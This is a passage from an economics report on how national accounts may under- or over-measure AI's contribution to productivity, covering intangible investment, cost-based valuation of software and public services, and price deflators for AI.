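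When BEA makes this change in 2028, it will presumably revise growth in earlier years too. A forecaster who compares a new figure with a trend from before the revision would see a small acceleration that never happened.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of the error from all the intangibles that the accounts leave out. WIPO found that real investment in organisational capital grew by 4.9% a year between 2013 and 2023 and investment in brands by 4.4%, according to Channels TV's *AI boom drives intangible investment to record level* (2026). These rates cover a group of economies, but they suggest that uncounted investment grows about two points a year faster than GDP. If it makes up about 8% of true output, published growth in output per hour is too low by nearly 0.2 points. Nearly all of that decade came before generative AI, so the error affects both the old trend and the new figures,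 and it mostly cancels out when forecasters subtract one from the other.

### Inferring hidden assets from stock prices

Nobody records how much firms spend on reorganising themselves, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from stock prices. If investors value a company at more than the replacement cost of its recorded assets, one explanation is that it owns assets its books leave out. Economists call the ratio of market value to replacement cost Tobin's q. If firms with an extra dollar of research capital tend to be worth two dollars more, the method counts the second dollar as the value of unrecorded assets that accompany research.

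This comparison used about 268,000 annual observations of American listed companies from 1962 to 2017. Each dollar of total recorded assets was associated with almost exactly one dollar of market value. Each dollar of research capital was associated with $2.73 in the simplest version, and with $2.16 after allowing for permanent differences between companies and changes that affected all companies in a given year. Adding a measure of accumulated spending on sales and administration, which may reflect organisational capital, lowered the figure to between $1.51 and $1.95.

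They had no comparable company data for software and computers, so they assumed that each dollar of these came with $9 of hidden assets, for a total value of $10. They based this on an earlier study that had estimated a total of about $12, with a standard error of $4. They also tried totals of $5, $3 and $2.

The size of the correction differed widely among the three technologies. Companies had invested in research at a steady pace for decades, so missing output and missing input nearly cancelled, and corrected TFP was 1.6% below the official level at the end of 2017. Correcting for computer hardware raised the level of TFP by 3.2% at the end of 2016. Correcting for software raised it the most, by about 12.4% at the start of 2017, because software investment was still growing much faster than other investment. With all three corrections combined, TFP was 15.9% above the official level by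 the end of 2017.

That 15.9% built up over several decades, and it does not explain why productivity growth slowed after 2004:

| TFP growth, % a year | Published | Corrected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995–2004 | 1.63 | 2.20 | +0.57 |
| 2005–2017 | 0.40 | 0.71 | +0.31 |
| Slowdown | 1.23 | 1.49 | |

Adjusting for intangible investment makes the productivity slowdown larger, because the accounts missed more growth before 2004 than after. Syverson (2022) pointed out in a talk on the J-curve paper that mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if the accounts began missing more growth around the time the slowdown started.

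The size of the correction depends on the assumption about software. If each dollar of it came with $1 of hidden assets instead of $9, the 12.4% would shrink to between 1% and 2% by simple proportion. The calculation also assumes that the hidden stock grows exactly as fast as ordinary capital. This removes the term that makes the gap negative in the late case, so the −0.3 points in the table of made-up cases would be only about −0.03. The method is therefore better at finding growth that the accounts miss than growth that they overstate. WIPO's figures, reported by Channels TV, suggest that the equal-growth assumption is doubtful, since intangible investment grew by 5.5% a year between 2020 and 2025 and tangible investment by 3.2%.

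### Estimates for AI

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI had a small effect. Companies had invested an estimated $26 billion to $39 billion in AI in 2016. American GDP growth was 0.55 percentage points lower in 2010–2017 than in 2000–2007, a gap equal to $107 billion of the 2017 GDP of $19.5 trillion. AI could account for that $107 billion in 2017 if each dollar of recorded AI investment came with $2.70 to $4.10 of hidden investment. They considered this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when companies spent much less on AI.

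The calculation is generous even for 2017. Hidden investment of $107 billion raises the level of GDP by 0.55%, but it adds 0.55 points to growth only if there was none the year before. Hidden investment would have had to rise by $107 billion every year from 2010 to 2017, reaching more than $850 billion in 2017, to add that much to growth each year.

The same distinction applies to an estimate for Australia, where organisations were expected to spend 1.9 billion dollars on AI in 2022. Syverson assumed that each of those dollars came with about five dollars of hidden investment, which would make true GDP 0.4% higher than recorded. The spending was expected to grow by 24% a year, so the effect on growth is 0.4% × (24% − 2%), or just under 0.1 percentage points.

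Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025), in *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, divide the economy into a part that creates knowledge, such as software and research, and a part that uses it to make everything else. AI can raise productivity in the first part (the production effect) and give the second part more and better software to work with (the use effect). They find that software, including the research behind it, accounted for half of American labour productivity growth of 2.0% a year between 2017 and 2024, and for half of the 1.2-point increase over the 2012 to 2017 rate. They conclude from this that AI is already visible in the official statistics.

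This result counts against the view that the accounts hide AI's productivity gains, because statisticians already count software and the gains from it showed up in published figures. But it is weak evidence about AI in particular, because the calculation covers all software and most of the period came before ChatGPT. In the 2023 survey discussed earlier, fewer than 5% of American companies said they used AI.

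Bontadini and colleagues also estimate that AI could eventually add as much as one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, and about 0.3 points in Europe. They expect AI to affect economy-wide productivity sooner than earlier technologies did, because it improves software, which is already a large activity. Software makes up about 4% of GDP in some economies, a share that steam engine production did not reach in Britain until the 1860s, about a century after the technology appeared.

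None of these estimates gives the gap for 2026, but working time sets a rough limit on it, because training, testing and redesigning work take paid hours. Employees' pay and benefits are about half of GDP, so hiding one percentage point of growth would require them to move about 2% of their paid time from work the accounts count to work they don't. That is nearly 50 minutes of a 40-hour week, and hiding another point the next year would take another 50 minutes. If each hour of this work also uses equipment and bought-in services, less time would be needed, perhaps half as much.

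Fifty minutes is a lot when many people hardly use AI. Brookings cites a Gallup survey from the end of 2025 in which nearly 26% of workers used AI daily or several times a week. If only those workers did the extra work, each would have to spend about three more hours a week building lasting assets than a year earlier. An increase of half an hour to an hour for each of them seems more believable, and would hide 0.15 to 0.3 points of growth. A reasonable guess for 2026 is therefore a gap of 0.1 to 0.3 points a year from uncounted AI investment. This holds only if the hours went into something useful, since time spent on a failed pilot project is not useful investment.

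### Objections to the J-curve

Stock prices may reflect things other than hidden assets. A company with little competition can charge high prices, and investors will pay for the resulting profits even if the company has no assets missing from the accounts. Investors may also be too optimistic. The method allows for neither possibility, because it assumes that competition is perfect and that markets price companies correctly. The estimated value of a dollar of research capital also varies substantially from year to year, which suggests a problem with the estimates, because the know-how behind that capital can hardly change that fast.

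Investors valued ordinary recorded assets at almost exactly what they cost, which supports the method because it would be odd if stock prices were too high across the board. The research result also holds when each company is compared with itself over time, so it doesn't only reflect some companies being permanently more profitable. This evidence gives less support to the software result, because the crucial number there came from another study. Cost-based estimates, like BEA's for data, avoid the problem of inflated stock prices because they add up what firms spent rather than what investors hope to earn. That makes them safer for AI companies, whose stock prices depend so much on expected profits.

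AI assets may also lose value too quickly for a large stock to build up. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales of AI models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. The typical leading model lost half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period. Their central estimate is that models depreciate by 96% a year, mostly because rivals release better ones. BEA assumes 33% a year for in-house software and between 10% and 40% for research, depending on the industry.

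Faster depreciation makes the J-curve shallower. Suppose that unmeasured investment grows steadily at rate g, the stock depreciates at rate d, and investors require a return of r. The stock then equals one year's investment divided by (g + d), and each dollar of it must earn r + d. Putting these into the simple formula gives

gap in TFP growth = u × g × (g − r) / (g + d)

With u at 2%, g at 30% and r at 10%, the gap is 0.17 points at BEA's depreciation rate for in-house software (0.4 as a continuous rate) and 0.03 points at the rate for AI models (3.2). The gap is smaller for models because they wear out within months, so their cost as an input catches up with their value as output almost immediately. The correction to output per hour is the same at both rates, since GDP does not subtract depreciation, but much of the extra output only replaces what has become obsolete. Zhang and colleagues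 calculate that three-quarters or more of spending on model versions goes to such replacement.

The objection applies less to the other assets firms build around AI. The models themselves are software or research, which the accounts are supposed to count already. The know-how a developer carries from one model to the next also lasts longer than the models do, losing roughly 40% to 50% of its value a year. On OpenRouter, models used for translation did not lose share, and large companies with negotiated contracts, which OpenRouter does not cover, probably switch models more slowly. A trained workforce or a redesigned claims department may stay useful through many generations of models. Prompt libraries and internal tests are less durable, because a firm has to recheck and sometimes rebuild them when it changes models. Nobody seems to have measured how long these assets last.

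A more basic worry is that forecasters can use the J-curve to explain away any disappointing figure. They can take weak productivity growth as a sign that firms are still investing, and strong growth as a sign that the investment has paid off. Long delays have happened before. Syverson notes that more than half of American factories still had no electricity in 1919, thirty years after alternating-current systems had become standardised. If a payoff may take thirty years, even ten years of weak growth can't disprove a forecast that it is coming.

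In its mathematical form, though, the theory can be tested and found wrong. It produced almost no correction for research, and it did not explain the slowdown after 2004, even though doing so would have been convenient. It also limits how long a gap between measured and actual growth can last. Unmeasured investment that starts at 2% of output and grows by 30% a year will reach about 7% of output in five years, close to the share of all uncounted intangibles today. It can't keep growing at that pace for long, so a gap of half a percentage point has to shrink.

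A forecaster who uses the J-curve to discount the figures for 2026 should therefore write down now how much hidden investment there is, when its growth will slow, and how much published TFP growth should then rise. On the numbers above, the slowdown should come by about 2031. If surveys find no such investment, or if it levels off and TFP growth does not pick up over the next few years, the weak figures for 2026 were probably right.

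## Adjusting for output that is valued by its cost

Statisticians can value a program that a company sells at its sale price. Programs that a company writes for its own use have no sale price, and neither do government services such as deciding benefit claims, so statisticians add up what the work cost. National accounts count this output, unlike the training and reorganisation that firms do around AI. But if AI makes it cheaper to write the programs or decide the claims, the recorded value of the output falls too.

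If statisticians also use input growth to measure output growth, measured TFP growth is zero by construction. A team that does the same work with half the staff then appears to produce about half as much.

Kuosmanen and Zhou (2025), in *Paradoxes of the public sector productivity measurement*, argue that measured productivity growth can be negative. Suppose a public clinic spends $1 million a year and can treat 10,000 patients. A free AI chatbot then screens enquiries, and the same staff can treat 11,000. Output valued at cost is still $1 million, so it falls by 9% relative to what the clinic's staff and equipment should now produce. To detect this fall, an analyst would have to know how much the clinic's capacity had grown. Ordinary growth accounting just subtracts input growth from output growth, which gives zero here, so zero is the better working assumption for published figures.

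### In-house software

Suppose a company spends $1.5 million on ten programmers to build a system for running its warehouses. The next year it needs another system of the same kind, and five programmers with AI coding tools build it for $750,000, plus $100,000 for AI services. The company gets as much as before, but its recorded investment falls 43%, from $1.5 million to $850,000.

This is the fall in money terms. Real investment also depends on the deflator:

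| What the deflator follows | Change in deflator | Change in recorded real investment |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers' pay, which has not changed | 0% | −43% |
| The official index, at its average pace since 2017 | −1.7% | −42% |
| Half pay, half packaged software that gets 10% cheaper | −5% | −40% |
| The cost of a comparable system | −43% | 0% |

Only the last deflator gives the right answer, and BEA's is much closer to the first. *Chapter 6* (2019) of BEA's handbook of methods describes its deflator as a weighted average of the price of packaged software and an index of programmers' wages and other costs. BEA adjusts the cost index for productivity growth, but mainly using a general BLS productivity index, not a measure of how fast programmers work. BEA's *Updated Summary of NIPA Methodologies* (2025) still describes a cost index based mainly on wages in selected occupations and on producer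 prices. AI coding can therefore lower the deflator only indirectly, by making packaged software cheaper or by raising measured productivity elsewhere.

BEA's *Price Index for Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* shows little sign of either. The index for in-house software fell by 11% between 2017 and 2024, but by less than 1% over the last two of those years, when AI coding tools were spreading. BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026) lists new deflators for several kinds of consumer spending, including software, but no change for software that firms write themselves.

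The estimate in money terms also has problems, because BEA doesn't observe individual projects. It multiplies the number of programmers and systems analysts in each industry by their average wage, and assumes that they spend half their time on new in-house software. It then scales up the result to cover benefits, equipment and bought-in inputs. The ratio for bought-in inputs comes mainly from a census that takes place every five years, so the estimate would not directly include the $100,000 of AI services in the example. Until BEA updated the ratio, recorded investment would fall by 50% instead of 43%. If an accountant built a useful tool with a coding agent, BEA would record nothing, because it counts only programmers and analysts.

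For the most recent quarters, BEA extrapolates firms' investment in software they make for their own use from employment in a few computer-related industries. If AI led software publishers to lay off staff, BEA's early estimates would show banks and retailers investing less in their own software, even if they weren't.

### Whether AI coding has moved the software figures

Recorded investment in in-house software rose from $84.3 billion in 2022 to $93.0 billion in 2023 and $97.4 billion in 2024, according to BEA's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. In real terms, it grew by 10% in 2023 and 5% in 2024. It should have fallen if firms had used AI mainly to cut programming staff.

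*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, reports that the in-house share of American software investment fell from 14.0% in 2022 to 13.3% in 2025, while the share of packaged software rose from 46.3% to 49.6%. But total software investment was 27% higher in 2025 than in 2022, according to BEA's *Real gross domestic product* series for software, so spending on in-house software probably still rose by about a fifth.

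The same study cites a survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had skipped at least one software purchase because its own staff could build what it needed with coding agents. These decisions can lower recorded investment. If a firm builds a tool for $5,000 instead of paying $50,000 for a long-term licence to an equivalent one, investment is $45,000 lower but the firm is no worse equipped. The survey is evidence that this happens, but it does not measure how much money is involved, and the national figures show no shift from buying to building.

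Programmers may be building much more software than before for the same pay, or AI may have changed their output very little. BEA's method would give nearly the same figures in both cases, so the absence of a jump is hardly evidence for or against large gains in programming.

### Research, AI models and data

BEA also values most research and development at cost, and deflates it using an index based mainly on wages, with a similar allowance for productivity. This category includes the development of software that a company will copy and sell, so it should cover much of what AI developers spend on new models. If a developer spends $1 billion on a model this year and $1 billion on a far better one next year, recorded real investment will hardly change.

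Coyle and Poquiz raise a more extreme case. Designs, written material and video can count as investment if a firm uses them for several years, and AI can now produce them at almost no cost to the user. An advertising film that once cost $100,000 might enter the accounts at close to zero, even if it brings in as many customers as before.

Recorded investment in AI could also be too high in a year when companies overpay or waste a lot of money. If AI companies outbid one another for the same researchers, spending on research rises, and a deflator based on average wages in broad industries will remove only part of the increase. Failed training runs also count at full cost.

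Valuation at cost will soon cover more of the economy, because BEA plans to use it for in-house data when it adds that data to GDP. Santiago Calderón assumes that the share of each occupation's time spent producing data stays the same from year to year. If AI took over digitising records and firms cut the staff who did it, recorded investment in data would fall even if the databases were as good as before.

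### Schools, hospitals and government offices

Most government services have no market price either. BEA sets the value added of general government equal to employees' pay plus the depreciation of buildings, equipment and other assets. General government excludes publicly owned businesses such as the postal service. In 2024, pay was $2,368 billion, according to DBnomics' *Compensation of general government employees*, and depreciation was $692 billion. The sum, $3,060 billion, matches the figure in BEA's *Gross value added* table.

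BEA measures the real output of government employees by their number and hours, adjusted for the grade of federal civilian staff and the education and experience of teachers. In 2025 the value added of general government rose by 4.6% in money terms, but BEA's *Real gross value added* series shows no growth, so the entire increase counts as higher prices. The real growth figure would have been the same whether public services improved or deteriorated that year.

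The alternative is to count what public services do, such as teaching pupils and treating patients. Under European Union rules, member countries should do this for health and education, which individuals receive, but may measure defence and general administration by their inputs. Britain began to adopt direct measures in 1998.

An AI tool that halves paperwork shows how much the choice matters. Suppose 100 caseworkers in a benefits office spend half their time on paperwork and decide 10,000 claims a year. The tool frees a quarter of their working time. Leaving aside the cost of the tool, the statistics would change as follows:

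| What the office does with the time | Output measured from staff hours | Output measured from claims |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all staff and decides more claims | 0% | +33% |
| Cuts staff by a quarter and decides as many claims | −25% | 0% |
| Keeps all staff and gives each claim more attention | 0% | 0%, unless statisticians adjust for quality |

If statisticians measure output from hours, recorded output per hour doesn't change in any of these cases. If they count claims, recorded output per hour rises by 33% in the first two. Neither method detects the third case without an adjustment for quality, such as one based on how many decisions claimants successfully appeal.

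Statisticians who count services directly still need weights to add a hip operation to a vaccination, and without prices they use unit costs. Kuosmanen and Zhou prove that this can bring back the original problem. If a clinic treats 1,000 patients for $200,000 one year and 1,200 for the same amount the next, the unit cost falls from $200 to $167. Multiplying each year's patients by that year's unit cost gives $200,000 both times, so measured output doesn't grow. But this proof uses current unit costs. If statisticians apply the first year's unit cost to both years, as an ordinary volume index does, output rises from $200,000 to $240,000, the correct 20%. Kuosmanen and Zhou would prefer to weight services by what people would be willing to pay for them, which would also help to account for improvements in care. Such estimates are hard to produce every quarter, though.

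In Britain, direct measures of public output have picked up large changes but have been hard to interpret. When schools closed and hospitals postponed operations in 2020, measured public output fell steeply even though most staff were still being paid. Countries that relied more on inputs to measure output recorded smaller falls. British statisticians then had to decide how much a remote lesson was worth compared with an ordinary one. Tony Atkinson, an economist Britain had asked to review its methods, had recommended in 2005 that statisticians adjust for quality as well as count activities. Valuing AI tutoring or triage would raise the same difficulty.

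Measured productivity may not rise even when statisticians count output directly. Kuosmanen and Zhou show that measured TFP in education and in health and social work fell substantially in Britain and Finland between 1995 and 2020, and they argue that valuing output at cost makes such figures misleading. But both countries count much of this output directly, so another possible explanation is that spending per pupil and per patient rose faster than the results statisticians could measure.

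### How much of the economy is exposed

BEA's figures for 2024, when GDP was $29,298 billion, give the share of the economy that depends on these methods:

| Output | Billion dollars | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| In-house software | 97 | 0.3% |
| Private research and development | 797 | 2.7% |
| General government, employees' pay | 2,368 | 8.1% |
| General government, depreciation | 692 | 2.4% |
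| Services of non-profit bodies, net of sales | 613 | 2.1% |

The total is a little under 16% of GDP. The research figure includes work that companies buy from others, which BEA deflates in much the same way. Custom software, which outside developers write for a single client, is roughly another 0.9% of GDP. BEA values it at what clients pay but deflates it with the same index as in-house software. If AI competition cut the price of a given system by 20%, most of the cut would appear as a fall in real output.

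Government and non-profit bodies produce most of the output that is valued by its cost. The BLS productivity figure that people usually quote, 2.1% growth in output per hour, covers nonfarm business, which excludes both. A forecaster should therefore correct for public services when using GDP growth, but not when using the BLS figure.

In-house software, custom software and research together are at most about 5% of nonfarm business output, with software at about 1.6% and research at 3.6%. If AI lets programmers produce 10% more per dollar this year than last, and researchers 3% more, beyond any gain that the deflators already include, published growth would be too low by 0.16 + 0.11, or nearly 0.3 percentage points. If both gains were half as large, it would be too low by a little over 0.1 points. The assumed gains are guesses, but 0.1 to 0.3 points is a reasonable range for 2026. This error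 is separate from the earlier estimate for uncounted intangibles, which covered hours that the accounts leave out of investment altogether.

A much larger error is possible if AI greatly speeds up research. A 20% rise in what researchers produce per dollar would add 0.7 points to true business growth in that year, but almost none of it would appear in measured growth at first. This matters to forecasters who expect AI research to be among the first activities that AI transforms. If the research led to better or cheaper products, the gain would show up before long, provided statisticians measured those products correctly.

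A little more GDP growth could go unmeasured in the public sector. If a quarter of government employees used AI regularly, saved 4% of their time and spent it all on providing more services, the government workforce's output would rise by 1%, and the accounts would understate GDP growth by about 0.08 points. For the accounts to understate growth by half a point in a single year, government employees would have to produce about 6% more than the year before.

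As with uncounted intangibles, the old trend omits earlier gains in government, so missing growth can hide an acceleration only if the amount missing increases.

### Where the savings can reappear

People whom AI frees from one job can produce something else, and the accounts record that output if it is sold, but this recovers only part of the missing gain. Suppose the five programmers whom the warehouse company no longer needs join a software firm and add $750,000 to its output. Together with the $850,000 in-house system, recorded output is $1.6 million, compared with $1.5 million before. If the system is valued at its original cost of $1.5 million, the true total is $2.25 million. The programmers' new work makes up for the recorded fall in investment, but $650,000 of the $750,000 gain is still missing.

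The same thing happens when a government cuts staff who then find work in business. Their new output raises GDP by about as much as their departure lowered it, even if the government provides the same services as before. Nonfarm business gains both output and hours, so its productivity need not change much.

In-house software also helps to produce things that companies sell. If the new warehouse system makes deliveries cheaper and the company lowers its prices, statisticians with a good price index will record any growth in sales as real output. Some of the missing investment can then show up as overstated growth in published TFP, as in the J-curve.

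If a government uses its savings to cut taxes, households have more to spend, and public budgets will show lower costs for the same number of pupils, patients or claims. If staff instead use the time saved to answer letters more carefully or make fewer mistakes, neither effect appears, and finding the gains would require data on errors, complaints and waiting times.

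## Adjusting for prices, quality improvements and free services

Most services have a price, and statisticians use a deflator to split growth in spending on them into higher prices and more output. AI makes this harder because it can make a service better or faster without changing what it is called or how much customers are charged. Some AI services are also free, so there is no spending to split.

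### How a better service becomes apparent inflation

Suppose a consulting firm does 100 cost reviews a year. Each takes 400 hours at $300 an hour, less a 10% discount, so clients pay $108,000 per review and $10.8 million in total. The next year the consultants use AI to check every invoice instead of a sample. They find more savings, so each review is worth 8% more to clients, and the firm raises its rate by 10%.

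Clients now spend $11.88 million, 10% more than before. A price index that follows the cost of a 400-hour review also rises by 10%, so statisticians count the whole improvement as inflation and record no real growth. If they had treated the better reviews as 8% more consulting, they would have recorded real growth of 8% and a price rise of 1.9%.

Something like this could be happening in legal services. BLS's *Producer Price Index* for the industry was 7.5% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, and most of the rise came in January and February, when many law firms set new rates. In FRED's *Producer Price Index by Industry*, the index for lawyers' offices was almost the same in October as in June. If AI had made lawyers' work 2% better over the year to March, true price growth would have been 5.4%, and real output would have grown about two points faster than recorded. But law firms also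 raise their rates when demand is strong or lawyers' pay goes up, so the jump in prices is not evidence that the work improved.

### How agencies price services today

To measure consulting prices, BLS asks firms to select real contracts and report each month what the same project would cost now, according to its *New Producer Price Indexes for Management Consulting Services*. Firms update their hourly rates, their expenses and the share of their full rates that they collect after discounts. The hours stay fixed unless the project now needs more or fewer, in which case BLS counts the difference as a price change.

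This rule gives the right answer when AI saves time, provided that firms report the new hours:

| What changes at the consulting firm | Clients' spending | Recorded price | Recorded real output | True real output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews are 8% better and the rate rises 10% | +10% | +10% | 0% | +8% |
| Reviews take 300 hours, and the firm reports 300 | −25% | −25% | 0% | 0% |
| Reviews take 300 hours, but the firm still reports 400 | −25% | 0% | −25% | 0% |
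| Reviews take 300 hours, and the firm charges the old fee | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If a review that used to take 400 hours now takes 300, true output per hour rises by 33%. The statistics miss this gain only if the firm keeps reporting 400 hours, which could easily happen if it fills in the form by updating last month's rates. BLS's method therefore accounts for faster work better than a simple index of hourly rates would, but it has no comparable step for better advice that takes the same time.

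Success fees have a similar weakness. Some consultants earn a bonus if a project reaches a target, and BLS asks them what the bonus would be if it did. If AI helped them reach the target more often, BLS would not count that as better output. For executive search, BLS uses the recruiter's fee, which is a percentage of the new manager's first-year pay. The index therefore rises with managers' salaries, even if recruiters using AI fill the post in half the time.

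Legal price indexes jump each January, which suggests that they depend heavily on billing rates. The deflators for custom and in-house software partly follow programmers' wages. Highfill and colleagues report that BEA's deflators for chips, software and computer services draw on sources including producer and consumer price indexes and private data. None of these deflators covers AI products alone.

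In health care, price indexes mostly track what patients and insurers pay for a given treatment. If AI helps a radiologist find more tumours for the same fee, neither the price nor recorded output changes. Coyle and Poquiz point out that better diagnosis can even reduce spending by preventing errors that would have required further treatment. Agencies normally adjust for quality by comparing the prices of identical products in two periods, or by estimating how much buyers pay for each feature. AI services improve within months and in ways that are hard to list as features, so neither method works well for them.

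### Why some pricing errors cancel

An error in measuring the price of AI that businesses buy has no effect on GDP. For example, an economy might have one AI company and a consulting industry. In the first year, the company sells $10 billion of AI services to the consultants, who sell $100 billion of advice to households. In the second year, the price of AI halves, and the consultants use twice as much for the same $10 billion. They also produce 4% more advice, and statisticians measure that increase correctly.

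| Billion dollars, at first-year prices | First year | Second year, with the correct AI price | Second year, if statisticians miss the price fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company's output | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Consultants' output | 100 | 104 | 104 |
| Consultants' AI inputs | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Consultants' value added | 90 | 84 | 94 |
| GDP | 100 | 104 | 104 |

If statisticians miss the price fall, they understate the AI company's real output by $10 billion. They also understate the consultants' real inputs by $10 billion, which overstates the consultants' value added by the same amount. GDP is $104 billion either way, so the error only moves measured productivity growth from one industry to the other. The AI company seems to have made no progress, while the consultants seem to have produced more advice with the same amount of AI.

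The two errors match because statisticians apply the same price to the seller's output and the buyer's input. Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* that BEA assumes in its industry accounts that every industry pays the same price for a given input.

When a household buys the AI service, there is no business customer whose inputs could offset the error. The same is true of exports, because the customer's inputs belong to another country's accounts, and of AI that firms buy as a lasting asset. Imports work in the opposite direction. The effect on GDP growth is therefore roughly

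growth missed = price fall missed × (household and government purchases + investment + exports − imports)

where each purchase of AI products is a share of GDP. If these come to 0.5% of GDP on balance and the index misses a price fall of 10%, published growth is about 0.05 points too low. When American firms invest in an imported AI server, investment and imports are wrong by the same amount and GDP is right. Statisticians will still underestimate how much capital firms have, which makes TFP growth look too high.

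The cancellation applies only to the price of AI itself. If AI improves the advice or medical care that households buy, a deflator that misses the improvement understates GDP growth. Suppose services that AI could improve make up a fifth of final purchases, and price indexes miss an improvement of 1% a year. Published growth would be 0.2 percentage points too low. To understate growth by a full point, price indexes would have to miss a 5% improvement across all of those services in a single year. Most firms still use AI lightly, so a gap of zero to 0.2 points seems a fair guess for 2026.

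### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output

The largest published estimates of mispriced AI come from *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026). The paper estimates how much computing AI uses in the United States, rather than adding up sales, and then adjusts for how much more each unit of computing can do.

Korinek and McKelvey start with projections of electricity use in data centres. They use the power needs of each type of chip to estimate how many hours the chips ran, and rental prices to value that computing. By this method, American spending on AI computing rose from $36.9 billion in 2023 to $219.2 billion in 2025. Global data on chip sales show even faster growth. Nobody publishes how this computing is divided between training new models and inference, which means running finished models to answer requests, so they assume an equal split.

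For inference, they use prices from the OpenRouter marketplace, where developers pay by the token, a fragment of a word. They group models by benchmark score and track the lowest price in each group. That price has fallen by about 97% a year, so each year a dollar buys 35 times as many tokens at the same level of capability. But models also write longer answers, using about 2.2 times as many tokens per answer each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives 16 times as many answers per dollar each year, or a price fall of 94%. For training, they use research finding that the computing needed to reach a given performance falls by about two-thirds a year.

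The growth in inference output follows directly. Spending rose about 2.4 times in 2025 and each dollar bought 16 times as much, which makes output about 39 times as large. Training grew more slowly:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing, billion dollars | 36.9 | 90.5 | 219.2 |
| Computing, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
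| Growth in quality-adjusted AI output | | 2,290% | 2,271% |
| Nominal "AI GDP", billion dollars | 41.9 | 102.5 | 250.7 |
| Growth in real "AI GDP" | | 2,600% | 2,658% |

"AI GDP" is their term for the GDP of an imaginary island that holds all the country's data centres and AI laboratories. The island imports electricity and human labour, and exports AI services to everyone else. In 2025 it produced $109.6 billion of model training and $164.4 billion of services, and spent $23.2 billion on power and labour, which leaves an AI GDP of $250.7 billion. The services figure is estimated by assuming that companies charge one and a half times what the computing costs them, not taken from recorded sales.

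Korinek and McKelvey then calculate an upper bound for the whole economy. If every improvement in AI passed into final output, real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025. But standard accounting treats most AI services as intermediate inputs, so errors in their price cancel out in GDP. The bound would apply only if final products had improved by as much and price indexes had missed that improvement too. Korinek and McKelvey do not claim that this has happened, or that errors in measuring AI noticeably affect today's headline figures.

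The 4 points also depend on which prices are used to weight AI's growth, as a rough reconstruction shows. AI services were worth about 0.23% of GDP in 2024. At 2024 prices, counting a 39-fold increase instead of a 2.4-fold one adds about 8 points to growth in 2025. At 2025 prices, after AI became much cheaper, it adds about 0.2 points. BEA's growth formula averages the two, which gives a little over 4. If statisticians updated the prices every month instead of every year, the same data would give about one point. The formula works well for most products but becomes unreliable when a price falls by 94% in a year.

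Errors in measuring the prices of household purchases do not cancel out in GDP, but these purchases are small. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate worldwide consumer revenue from AI tools at about $14.2 billion in 2025, or about 0.05% of American GDP. Even if quality-adjusted prices for these consumers fell by 94% and statisticians missed the entire decline, measured growth would be only about 0.13 percentage points too low, assuming prices are updated monthly. Sales to foreign businesses would add to this error because they are exports.

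### From benchmark scores to economic value

All of these growth rates depend on the assumptions that AI models with equal benchmark scores are equally valuable, and that 16 times as much AI is worth 16 times as much. Suppose a company paid $1,000 for AI to summarise 1,000 contracts. A year later it can get the same summaries for about $63, a real saving of about $937. If it still spends $1,000, it can summarise 16,000 contracts. Using the deflator means counting each of the 15,000 extra summaries as worth the same as each of the first 1,000, but they are probably worth less, because the company probably started with the contracts it most needed to understand.

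The assumption gives implausible results when carried over two years. Korinek and McKelvey's "AI GDP" for 2025 is $31.2 trillion at 2023 prices, more than the $29.3 trillion the whole American economy produced in 2024. People use that much AI only because its price has fallen so much.

Surveys of users offer a rough test of whether AI's usefulness is growing as fast as its quality-adjusted output. A price fall of 94% a year means that a dollar buys about six times as much AI after eight months. Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked Americans in July 2025, and again eight months later, how much they would have to be paid to give up AI tools for a month. The average rose by 27%. The median rose more, from about $3.40 to $11.50, but still well short of sixfold. The comparison is inexact because the surveys measure the total value of AI to a user, not the value of a dollar's worth, but it suggests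 that usefulness is growing far more slowly than quality-adjusted output.

Buyers may also pay more than the index prices. Korinek and McKelvey follow the cheapest model at each capability level, but a company that stays with a familiar model does not benefit when a rival offers equal quality for less. They acknowledge that people use powerful models for simple tasks and that the link between benchmark scores and usefulness is uncertain. They also assume that AI companies' profit margins on inference have stayed about the same. If margins fell, part of the price decline was a transfer from AI companies to their customers rather than a gain in efficiency.

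BEA could soon provide better figures for the size of the AI industry. In June, Arora (2026) promised experimental statistics this year on how much AI production, such as building data centres and developing algorithms, contributes to the economy. Statisticians will still need a price index for AI to calculate real growth from spending figures.

### The precedent of computer chips

Statisticians have underestimated a fast price fall before, in computer chips, even though they knew chips were improving rapidly. Korinek and McKelvey cite 2018 work by the economists David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, who found that official indexes substantially understated how quickly quality-adjusted chip prices were falling. In fast-moving technology sectors, official price declines of 20–30% a year are unusual, so an index that falls by 94% is far outside normal practice.

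The error in chip prices did not hide a productivity boom. Chips remained a small part of GDP because each generation cost so much less per unit of performance, and most chips went into other products. Byrne and other economists concluded in 2016 that mismeasurement was real but too small to explain the productivity slowdown. Korinek and McKelvey accept this but argue that AI may eventually be different because it can replace labour.

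A large error in measuring AI server prices may have only a small effect on measured GDP. Suppose that investment in AI servers is 1% of GDP, that 70% of their value is imported, and that the price index fails to record a 20% fall in their price. Investment's measured contribution to GDP growth is then about 0.2 percentage points too low. Understated imports offset 0.14 points of this, so measured GDP growth is only 0.06 points too low. Prices could matter a lot for growth in chip and server manufacturing, as Highfill and colleagues argue, but the effect on total output will be smaller in a country that imports most of its servers.

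### Prices in industries that use AI

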